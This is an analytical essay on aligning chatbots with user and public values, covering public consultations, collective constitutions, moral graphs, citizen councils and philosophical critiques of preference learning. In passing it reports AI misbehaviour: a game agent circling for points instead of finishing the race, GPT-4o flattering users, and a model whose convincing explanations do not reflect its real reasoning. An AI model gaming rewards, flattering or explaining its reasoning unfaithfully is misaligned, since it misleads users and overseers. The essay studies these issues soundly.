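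These systems show that asking users continually is practical. They provide little evidence about people's values, because a programmer who keeps an edit is mostly indicating that the code works. Judging whether code works does not require choosing between people's values in the way that deciding how to console a stranger does.

### Does user feedback widen the range of values?

Jin and colleagues come closest to a measurement. They trained one model on data from 1,268 users and another on the same amount of data from 10, and the first did better on the held-out conversations. Requests in their data also varied more than those in HH (an average distance in meaning of 0.865, compared with 0.751), but only slightly more than those in HelpSteer2, a newer dataset (0.848).

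Neither result is about values. The first shows that training data from more people is better on average, but the average could rise while replies became worse for a minority, as they did for non-white participants in the PRISM simulation. The second concerns what people ask for, and people with the same outlook can ask about many different subjects.

A more direct test would use prompts like those of Zhang and colleagues, which let people choose among replies that express different values. Researchers could record how well a chatbot's answers suited people with each set of values before and after it learned from users. Meta already randomly assigns users to different versions of its chatbot and could show such prompts to a small sample of each group, including people who have never clicked a heart.

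## Public consultations on how models should behave

If a political campaign uses a chatbot to write a different message for each voter, only the campaign is a user. From user feedback, the developer would learn whether the campaign liked the messages, but not what the voters thought of receiving them. The voters can also take part in a public consultation, where people can say how a system should treat everyone, whether or not they use it.

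A consultation gathers views from different people, but it usually produces one set of rules for all users. It provides ongoing input only if somebody repeats it often.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, trained what they believe was the first language model to follow rules from a public consultation (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). A survey company recruited 1,002 adults in the United States who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, though it could not match them by race. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter removed the people least likely to have used a chatbot, though some of those who remained may never have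 used one either.

According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on the constitution Anthropic already used for its Claude models. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution could not carry out, such as having the AI report illegal activity. The average participant had voted on fewer than 40 of the 275 remaining statements.

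Polis divided the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the researchers ranked the statements by a score called group-aware consensus:

`score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees`

A statement accepted by 90% of each group scores 0.81, while one accepted by 99% of group A and 60% of group B scores 0.59. If group A made up 90% of participants, the second statement would have 95% support overall and would win an ordinary vote. The score ignores group size, so a small group can block a rule it dislikes, but it cannot get a rule adopted that only its members want, however much the rule matters to them.

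The researchers went down the public ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, mainly to avoid disrupting a training process designed for a document of that length. The cutoff score was 0.723, or about 85% agreement in both groups. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

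### What the public's rules changed

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both learned to be helpful from the same stored human ratings, so the consultation supplemented the preference dataset rather than replacing it. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

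| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

The 22-point Elo lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, and it was only just statistically significant. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. It also answered some controversial questions more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

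Although one model was trained on the public's wishes, its answers to opinion-poll questions resembled Americans' answers slightly less than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the principles about impartiality. If so, the consultation worked as intended, since people can want a chatbot to follow their rules without sharing their politics. A developer who judged success by resemblance to the public would have counted this result as a failure.

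Huang and colleagues had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution. Paid raters compared the two models, so nobody knows whether the 1,002 participants would have recognised their rules in the result. The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's commercial models. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

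### Agreeing on rules but not on cases

Participants agreed to a surprising degree. For the median statement, the votes for and against were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides, but votes on general principles are weak evidence for this, since hardly anyone will vote against honesty or respect. The researchers note that people may accept a principle and still disagree about how to apply it, and they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. For example, rules that the chatbot should be friendly and unbiased do not settle whether it should mention God to the grieving user.

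Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to keep people's values attached to particular situations. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, has four steps:

1. A participant reads a message that someone might send to a chatbot, for example from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and says how the chatbot should respond.
2. A language model interviews the participant about the reasons, and tries to get from slogans or general positions to what the participant would actually pay attention to when giving advice. It writes this up as a short description of a value.
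3. Participants see pairs of these values, with a story about a person who moved from one to the other, and say whether that person became wiser.
4. When people agree that the person did, the system draws an arrow from the first value to the second. The arrow applies only to that kind of situation.

The values and arrows form the moral graph. Suppose one participant wants the chatbot to remind grieving people of their faith, and another wants it to find out what gives this person comfort. If many people, including religious people, think the second value keeps what was good about the first and improves on it, an arrow runs from the first to the second. The values that many arrows point to rank highest. A value can therefore win even if few people started with it, which would not happen if the researchers just counted supporters.

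In a trial of the method, a representative sample of 500 Americans considered three deliberately divisive messages. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it often rose towards the top of the graph, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

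Language models that interview people may suggest the views they record, and this method shares that weakness. A story about somebody moving from one value to another already suggests that the change was an improvement. People may also agree on how to advise a girl considering an abortion and still disagree about abortion. In that case, the graph provides a good way for a chatbot to behave but doesn't resolve the moral question. Whether such agreement has any moral authority is a philosophical question. The study covered only how to collect and combine values, so it did not train a model on the graph.

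### What OpenAI adopted and declined

OpenAI also asked people about specific cases. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their ranking and scored the replies against a list of criteria. Three replies reflected different realistic opinions about how to answer and the fourth came from GPT-4o, so participants had more to choose between than raters usually do.

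OpenAI compared these rankings with its published specification, the Model Spec. It gave the Spec to another model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same replies accordingly. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

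The 80% does not show that the public endorses the Model Spec. If OpenAI counted pairs of replies, random guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that its ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. The model might therefore have agreed with participants fairly often even without the Spec. Ranking the replies again, once with no Spec and once with a deliberately different one, would show how much of the agreement comes from the document.

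OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into amendments. In the first, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept the ones that brought the ranking closer to the participants' own. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for instance that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for future research.

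An internal review then decided what to change. Two summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give the same account of the main decisions:

| Participants' preference | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted as a clarification. The Spec now allows it on any topic, including a particular politician or party, if it does not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group |
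| Political content tailored to particular people | Declined, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until after more research and product work |

OpenAI had a good reason to decline the second proposal. Participants considered each prompt in isolation, and a single tailored message may look harmless even if a million would not. The person requesting such messages may also ignore the interests of the people who receive them. OpenAI could have asked participants about this trade-off, but its staff weighed the risk instead.

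The later history of the third proposal is better evidence of how much the participants' views counted. In October 2025, less than two months after OpenAI had deferred the proposal, chief executive Sam Altman defended a decision to allow erotica. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world". By March 2026 the company was backing away from the plan again. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports technical problems in testing and a shift towards business customers, who bring in more reliable revenue. OpenAI reversed its position twice in seven months for its own reasons, though public support may have helped the proposal at some point.

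### Agents that argue on people's behalf

Few people have time to take part in many consultations. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could take part for them. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, recruited Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. They analysed the responses of 746 people who had passed an attention check. Participants divided a budget among four priorities in AI safety policy. For privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

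Each participant tried three procedures, in random order and on randomly chosen topics:

- *Direct discussion.* The participant debated the budget with four AI agents playing invented people.
- *Representation by an agent.* An agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate.
- *A single AI.* One model interviewed the participant, read four simulated interviews and wrote the budget without any debate.

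In the first two procedures, a separate AI agent drafted the group's budget and revised it during the discussion. On a ten-point scale, participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Most preferred taking part themselves, but even in direct discussion they talked only with AI, not with other people. When the researchers asked them to imagine a discussion with other humans, they split evenly between preferring that and preferring an agent.

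Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The share depends a good deal on the measure. The middle columns below give each procedure's lead over the single AI in standard deviations, and the last two percentages come from dividing these rounded figures:

| Measure | Agents' lead | Direct discussion's lead | Share of gap recovered |
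|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Side-by-side rating at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the procedure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

Participants clearly preferred discussing directly to being represented by agents on three of the four measures. The difference on the fourth, fairness, was small enough to be chance. Poor representation did not seem to cause the preference, since participants generally agreed that their agent had expressed their opinions accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap. Some felt left out, and one wrote that their agent had been "steamrolled".

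An agent can also argue only from what the person it represents said at the start. Participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them. The difference is small, but if deliberation is partly meant to let people reconsider, sending an agent works against that purpose.

Some agents had more influence than others. In 5,947 discussions among agents for simulated people, the researchers measured how close the group's final budget came to what each person had wanted. For example, someone who wanted to divide the money 40–30–20–10 and got four equal shares would have a similarity of 80%, because 20% of the money would have to move to match their preference. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative, or state their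 preferences in numbers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Whether agents argued from logic or personal stories made no significant difference.

Giving each person one agent therefore does not give everyone equal influence. People who discovered that stubborn agents do better would tell theirs to be stubborn, and would gain at the expense of everyone who had not. If everyone did this, the advantage would mostly disappear, but the discussion might be worse. In the main study, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

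Agents may also agree too easily. In an earlier experiment, Anthis and colleagues had them write policy statements in ordinary language, and all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers introduced the budget task to force some disagreement. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared agents with a real public deliberation, South Korea's 2017 poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Its agents had participants' survey records but did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. Letting the agents debate did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone. This result counts against replacing a consultation with a simulation based on old surveys, but it does not show that a person's own agent would misrepresent them, because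 these agents had not interviewed anyone.

### Who counts as the public

"Asking the public" can mean asking different groups of people. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) considers three: users, people researchers recruit for studies and polls, and anyone who wants to report a problem.

Usage records show how people use a system, but not why they used it or what happened afterwards, and they leave out people who don't use it. This omission matters because opinions about AI differ so much between groups. Dai describes poll results in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

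Studies let researchers choose whom to ask and what to ask them. But Dai points out that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and it is unclear how this affects who takes part.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting individual reports of problems with an AI system already in use and looking for patterns among them. This could uncover problems that no researcher had thought to ask about. It would not show how common those problems are, because people who never learn of the scheme, or do not realise that an AI system affected them, will not report anything.

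Who should be consulted probably depends on the question. How bluntly a chatbot speaks to someone mostly affects that person, so non-users have little reason to overrule users who like bluntness. But rules on political persuasion, or on what a chatbot may write about a private individual, affect people who never use it. Non-users have as strong a claim as users to be heard on those rules, and a developer who recruits only people familiar with AI will miss many non-users.

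### Which consultations recur

Before the Claude experiment, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project worked together on a pilot in June 2023. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes how the pilot asked members of the American public to rank the risks of AI. The results were meant to inform tests of models and conditions for release. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people. The larger exercise followed in August 2025. OpenAI called it a first iteration but set no date for the next. OpenAI's consultations have recurred, but irregularly and in different forms. The consultation behind the public constitution and the trial of Moral Graph Elicitation each took place once.

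The Collective Intelligence Project comes closer to ongoing consultation with its Global Dialogues, a series of surveys of people in many countries about their experience of AI and what they want from it. The project's research director, Agnew, reports on a survey of 1,024 people in which nearly one in five considered it acceptable to form a romantic relationship with an AI, and more than one in ten would consider it themselves. Repeating such questions could show whether attitudes are changing, which a stored preference dataset cannot show. But a developer cannot determine from these results how a chatbot should respond to a user who proposes such a relationship.

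*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes Meta's public forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which have grown into a consortium of several companies, and civic assemblies on AI in Snohomish and Utah. Rose, who used to work at Meta, argues that institutions regain the public's trust by listening to it. His main example is Taiwan, where trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as the government introduced new ways to consult citizens. Other things also changed in Taiwan during those years, so the consultations may explain only part of the rise.

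### Whether developers have to listen

None of these exercises obliged a developer to do what participants asked. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one of several inputs, and OpenAI says it has led to many changes. But the company wrote in 2025 that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy of instructions, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users cannot override. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so even an approved change may take time to reach users.

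Companies can reasonably object that survey participants know little about how models work or what could go wrong. Rose's answer is that the public should set values and priorities and experts should put them into practice. The idea is attractive, but experts would still have to make choices about values when doing so. Huang and colleagues had to decide which statements to remove, how much agreement to require and how to word the results. If they had required less agreement, more contentious rules would have entered the constitution.

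*Experimental Publics*, a study of events where members of the public look for faults in AI systems, relates this problem to a 1920s dispute. The journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could know enough to direct public affairs, but the philosopher John Dewey thought they could learn through public discussion. Voting on 40 short statements gives people little chance to learn. A longer process would give them more opportunity, but it would cost more and include fewer people.

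### A randomly selected council

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three constitutions for AI models. The federal government would buy only models that followed one of them. Council members would serve for two years, after three months of training in AI. AI companies, research organisations, universities and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would check the submissions for missing components and undue risks, and test how models trained on them behave. Later councils could keep, amend or replace the three constitutions.

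Companies could still train models on other constitutions if they gave up federal contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks other large customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard. This would give the public more power than any existing consultation does, though through government purchasing rather than a legal duty.

The training period partly answers the objection about expertise. But Frazier would have experts from government and industry write the training materials, so companies could influence what council members learn about the companies' own products. Companies could also write many of the candidate constitutions. The council would then be much like raters who see only the replies a model produces, except that a petition could add another option and later councils could make amendments.

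Cost limits how many people can serve on the council. Paying 100 members $60,000 a year would cost $12 million per two-year term, not counting the cost of training them and testing models. A government could afford that, but 100 people cannot represent every minority. Under purely random selection, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have no member more than a third of the time.

The government would also have to verify that a model follows the constitution its maker has adopted. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to do this. In March 2026, OpenAI released test scenarios that cover as much of the Model Spec as possible, but it designed them for its own document. Frazier's council would need tests from someone other than the companies selling the models.

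## Philosophical arguments about learning values from preferences

Anyone who chooses a constitution for an AI model is deciding how the model ought to behave. A record of people's preferences describes what they want, and people sometimes want things that are bad for them or unfair to others. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far a developer can rely on such a record. Even perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences would not settle the disagreement.

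### The case for deferring to users

The usual argument for following users' preferences is based on autonomy. Gârbacea argues that a personalised model lets people define their own values, whereas a model trained on pooled preferences imposes the norms of whichever groups dominate the data.

Users also know more about their own lives than a developer does. A grieving user can tell whether a mention of God would comfort or annoy them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar argument economists have made against central planning. A planner would have to infer everyone's preferences from limited information, while people who decide for themselves can act on what they know.

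Many people would also distrust a company that overruled them for their own good, since it would probably rely on its own idea of what is good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of alignment but share this fear. They expect a single AI system built to benefit everybody to end in "a tyranny of creator values".

Gârbacea considers the objection that most users already seem satisfied with models trained on pooled preferences. She replies that they have nothing better to compare them with, and that overall satisfaction hides the people these models serve badly. She also accepts that some preferences are unstable, but thinks a system can learn which ones last (such as communication style) and which should vary with the situation (such as tolerance for risk).

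These replies give developers good reason to learn more about users, but they don't show that developers should always do what users prefer. Gârbacea herself says that a system that satisfies people's current preferences too well may remove the challenges that would have led them to change their minds. She suggests satisfying preferences as far as possible while still exposing users to diverse views, which many of them would want anyway. Someone would still have to decide how much exposure to give users who don't want it.

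### Six things a model could follow

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets for alignment. They can require quite different behaviour. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help staying up all night to finish an essay:

| Target | What the model follows | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | List ways to stay awake |
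| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | Help to get the essay finished |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | Chat, because the student always abandons essays to chat |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | Suggest writing in the morning, when the work will go faster |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Encourage sleep and asking for an extension |
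| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Refuse to write the essay, in fairness to other students |

Gabriel finds a fault in each of the first five. Following instructions literally can miss the point, as when an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. Intentions can be harmful. Many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and behaviour reveals little about what people want in emergencies, because emergencies are rare. People also choose things that hurt them, and some want to control or hurt others. Even a well-informed person can be cruel. Serving people's interests would protect them from their own mistakes, and people agree fairly widely that health and security matter, but stealing may also be in someone's interest.

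Most methods of learning from users capture something in the first four rows. A heart is a revealed preference, while a reflective interview like the one Blair and colleagues designed is meant to get closer to an informed preference. Neither can establish that a preference is good for the user or fair to others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment.

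Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. Even if developers found the true theory, they could not persuade everyone that it was true, so building it into their models would impose it on people who disagreed.

### Preferences shaped by hardship

One of Gabriel's objections to preferences comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities and little hope accept deprivation more easily. They may want less because they don't expect to get more. The political theorist Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

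Suppose a student from a poor family has always assumed that university is for other people. She asks a chatbot about jobs near home and says she doesn't want to hear about degrees. A chatbot that followed her preferences perfectly would never mention the Pell Grant. Even a model fitted to her alone would leave it out, so the problem is not that other people outvoted her, as they did the low-income students in Siththaranjan and colleagues' admissions example.

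The chatbot could mention the grant once anyway. If she then applied, her earlier preference would seem to have come from having no alternative. If she still wanted to work near home, the developer would have less reason to doubt that preference, although one piece of information may not undo a lifetime of low expectations.

Developers cannot discount a preference just because someone formed it in hard circumstances. Everyone adapts to their circumstances to some extent, so a company could use that reasoning to dismiss any preference it disliked, such as a devout user's wish for a modest life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate changes in preference from illegitimate ones. Offering an option and respecting the answer is therefore safer than hiding the option or pressing it on someone, because it does little harm if the developer has misjudged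 the person.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target even for people in good circumstances, because people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. In their account, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then decides. Someone comparing two letters of condolence might find one warmer and the other more honest, and pick the warmer one. That choice doesn't reveal how they would weigh warmth against honesty in a letter from their doctor.

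For narrow tasks this hardly matters. People planning a trip are usually willing to trade time against comfort, so a single reward score can represent their preferences. For a general assistant that someone uses over a long period, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aiming instead for the standards appropriate to its social role. They suggest that a good assistant remains uncertain about what a person wants and doesn't pretend to know which of two very different options is better. It should also, they say, put the person's values ahead of a passing request, let those values change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others directly.

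They argue that RLHF already works a little like this, because OpenAI's contractors were applying a standard for good responses, not reporting their own wishes. If so, the contractors were right to set aside their personal tastes, and critics should instead ask why OpenAI alone wrote the standard.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. They imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most users might say yes, but the copyright holders could reasonably object, and might deserve a veto, which they would not have if they were only counted among the users.

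Such negotiations may fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on, and that people can each have their own system where its use hardly affects others. But someone must work out what people would agree on, and if the developer does this, users must again trust the developer's judgement.

People may also disagree about which role a chatbot has. Many of the hearts Meta's users gave were for companionship, and a good companion may tease or take sides when a good assistant would not. Setting standards for each role would not settle which role applies. *Positive Alignment* (2026) supports role-based standards and calls for public discussion of which capacities models should cultivate in their users. Adding that question would make agreement harder, since people probably differ more about how to live well than about which dangers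 to avoid.

### The specification trap

Spizzirri argues that the problem lies deeper than the choice between preferences, principles and roles. In *The Specification Trap*, his case against fixed statements of values has four premises:

1. Facts about what people choose do not determine what anyone ought to do.
2. Some values have no common measure, so no single ranking can represent them completely.
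3. A fixed statement of values will fit badly in the new circumstances that AI systems themselves create.
4. The known remedies for each of these problems depend on something that another of them rules out.

He concludes that a fixed specification is not enough to keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and more autonomous.

The first premise, which comes from the philosopher David Hume, is that an argument needs a moral premise to reach a moral conclusion. The fact that a user wants a prayer does not by itself show that a chatbot should write one. That conclusion follows if the developer adds that grieving people should get the comfort they want, but no record of choices can establish this second claim. Spizzirri considers whether a developer could assume a moral framework and use data only to fill in the details, and replies that the assumption is itself a moral commitment. This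 is true, but every view about how a model should behave needs such a commitment, including his own. The first premise shows that developers must defend their moral assumptions, but it does not rule out using preference data once they have.

Some philosophers believe there are objective moral facts, which data about people might reveal. Spizzirri answers that these philosophers disagree about what the facts are, and that a developer would still need a way to tell whether a dataset had captured the facts or only people's biases.

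The second premise comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality can conflict without there being any correct way to weigh them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Call these options A and B. The person may find neither better, without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, even a small increase in income under A would settle the matter:

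`u(A with more income) > u(A) = u(B)`

Here u is any score that ranks the options. But the person may be just as torn after the increase, and then no set of scores can describe their preferences.

Developers could give each option several scores, one per value, and discard any option that is no better than another on any score and worse on at least one. Spizzirri points out that the system must still choose among the remaining options. It can weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, which he thinks is impractical on a large scale. That objection is fair for a system that moderates millions of posts, but in a chatbot conversation the person affected is already present, so the chatbot can explain the options and let them decide. Developers can reward it for doing so. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), reward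 functions can encode any desired behaviour, though they may not be the best way to express norms. The second premise is therefore more troubling when a system acts by itself, or when people with conflicting values are all affected by the result.

Spizzirri also rejects asking people how they want conflicts between their values resolved, because their answers would express further values, which can conflict in the same way.

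Spizzirri illustrates the third premise with a model that developers train to be transparent, meaning it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later, the model can produce clear and convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. Transparency could now mean either a clear explanation or a faithful one, and the original training did not distinguish between them. The example shows how a fixed standard can fail, but not how often or how soon. Most of the PRISM participants still endorsed their own instructions to an AI after two years, which suggests that at least some general wishes last.

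The fourth premise links the other three. For instance, keeping several scores helps with conflicting values, but data on people's choices cannot determine which scores to include, and the meaning of those scores may change. Spizzirri accepts that this does not prove every fixed specification must fail, and he says one is often adequate for tools with a limited task and outside monitoring. Many uses of chatbots are closer to such tools than to the autonomous systems that worry him most.

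### Whether asking continually is enough

Continual questioning helps most with the third premise. The first still applies, because a new answer is only a fact about what someone wants. The second also applies, because new answers can conflict as much as old ones, although a system that keeps asking can at least resolve conflicts case by case.

Even there, Spizzirri thinks it helps only partly. A developer who retrains a model on new preferences replaces one fixed target with another, and retraining more often doesn't change this in principle. Some systems adjust their parameters while in use, but their objective stays fixed. He wants systems that, through continuing interaction with people, can revise their concepts of value as well as their estimates of what people prefer.

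The GPT-4o update supports part of this argument. More thumbs-up clicks would not have corrected the model's flattery, because people first had to notice that users were approving of answers that weren't helpful. But OpenAI's staff could notice this and change their tests without a model that revises its own concepts. Spizzirri's alternative is necessary only if systems change the world faster than people can revise the standards.

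He acknowledges that such a system might develop values people did not want, or that someone might manipulate its development. He expects these risks to be manageable because researchers could watch the system develop, as psychologists watch children develop. The comparison is not very reassuring, since people have long experience of raising children and none of raising such a system.

### Aspirations and a moral floor

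In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that AI should follow what people aspire to when they reflect, not what they reward in the moment. People say they want accurate and honest answers but often reward flattery. Kazeev and Phan therefore propose three constraints that no user's preferences can loosen: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A model should be as competent as possible within these constraints, and should refuse if it cannot be useful without breaking one.

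For example, a model could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. It also could not exaggerate a treatment's benefits, even to persuade a patient to take it. Above the floor, models would adapt to local conventions and to legitimate differences in values, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation.

Kazeev and Phan cite surveys about *wasta*, the use of personal connections, in the Middle East to show that majorities can hold values that violate the floor. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs this way, but this describes a practice that many of them may resent. A more relevant result is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable. The rest may still not approve of bribery in general, since someone who would excuse it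 in one desperate case would not have answered "never". Kazeev and Phan describe such attitudes as rational adaptations to bad institutions, and fear that a chatbot that helped people act on them would help preserve those institutions.

They anticipate the objection that the floor reflects Western culture. They concede that their defence of it comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each requirement can be tested against something other than public opinion. Developers can check accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the model represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. This is a good reason not to decide by popular vote whether a model has met the floor, but it does not explain why the floor includes these requirements and not others. How easily a requirement can be tested does not show how important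 it is. Respect for people, for example, matters more than correct spelling but is harder to test.

The floor does not rule out some lawful harms to children, as one of their own examples shows. They argue against copying local values by citing an estimate from UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. But hitting a child at home is lawful in over 130 jurisdictions, and an honest, accurate and competent model could advise a parent there who wanted to do it. Competence would rule this out only if the goal was the child's wellbeing, and Kazeev and Phan treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate difference in values. They say separate safety limits on lawful but harmful outputs would remain. The child's protection would then depend on those limits, which also need a moral justification.

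Kazeev and Phan reject negotiated standards because people who accept corruption or discrimination might agree to standards that allow it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that the demanding version of their view requires a justification that nobody affected could reasonably reject, and that victims of discrimination could reasonably reject any justification for a standard that allows it. But deciding which objections are reasonable also requires moral judgement. Under negotiation, whoever decides who takes part and what counts as reasonable would settle some moral questions that a floor settles in advance.

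Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor with reasons and let affected communities challenge it. They say benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern it in practice, which gives the people who run these a good deal of power. Gabriel describes a similar problem with earlier codes of AI ethics. A 2019 review of 84 documents found that they converged on principles such as justice and privacy but disagreed about what these meant. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

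### When one user's choice affects someone else

Gârbacea also wants to limit personalisation according to who bears the consequences. Models could freely adapt their tone, length and level of detail, which mostly affect the user. They would need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what a model has learned about them, before adapting to users on value-laden or emotional subjects. Accuracy, safety and the prevention of harm to others would be the same for everyone.

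Her rule doesn't quite match her list. She would not allow a model to tell users comforting falsehoods they ask for, even though these may mislead nobody else, and she would also forbid content that could harm the users themselves. These limits may be sensible, but they rest on a judgement about what is good for users as well as on effects on others.

Her emphasis on consequences does help separate differences of taste from moral disagreements. If one person likes short answers and another likes long ones, giving each a chatbot fitted to their preference satisfies both. Moral disagreements are often about how people should treat one another, and giving each person a separate chatbot doesn't settle those.

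Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him read his partner's messages without her knowledge. He believes couples should have no secrets, but she believes she has a right to privacy. A chatbot fitted to his values would satisfy the only person in the conversation, but the case for deferring to users is much weaker here. His partner's autonomy matters as much as his. Knowing his own life well doesn't entitle him to decide what she must accept, and distrust of the developer doesn't justify giving him power over her.

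A subject can be serious without affecting others in this way. Whether God exists is not a matter of taste, but a religious condolence mainly affects the person who asked for it, so the chatbot can reasonably follow that person's beliefs. Conversely, bluntness is largely a matter of taste, but it affects others when a manager has a chatbot write blunt messages to the staff.

"Affecting others" also has to mean more than offending them. Some people would object to a stranger's chatbot writing erotica, even if they never saw it. Gabriel warns that automatically counting preferences about other people's private conduct would restrict those people's freedom. He cites the philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which would let people do as they wish unless they harm others. People with different moral views will still disagree about what counts as harm.

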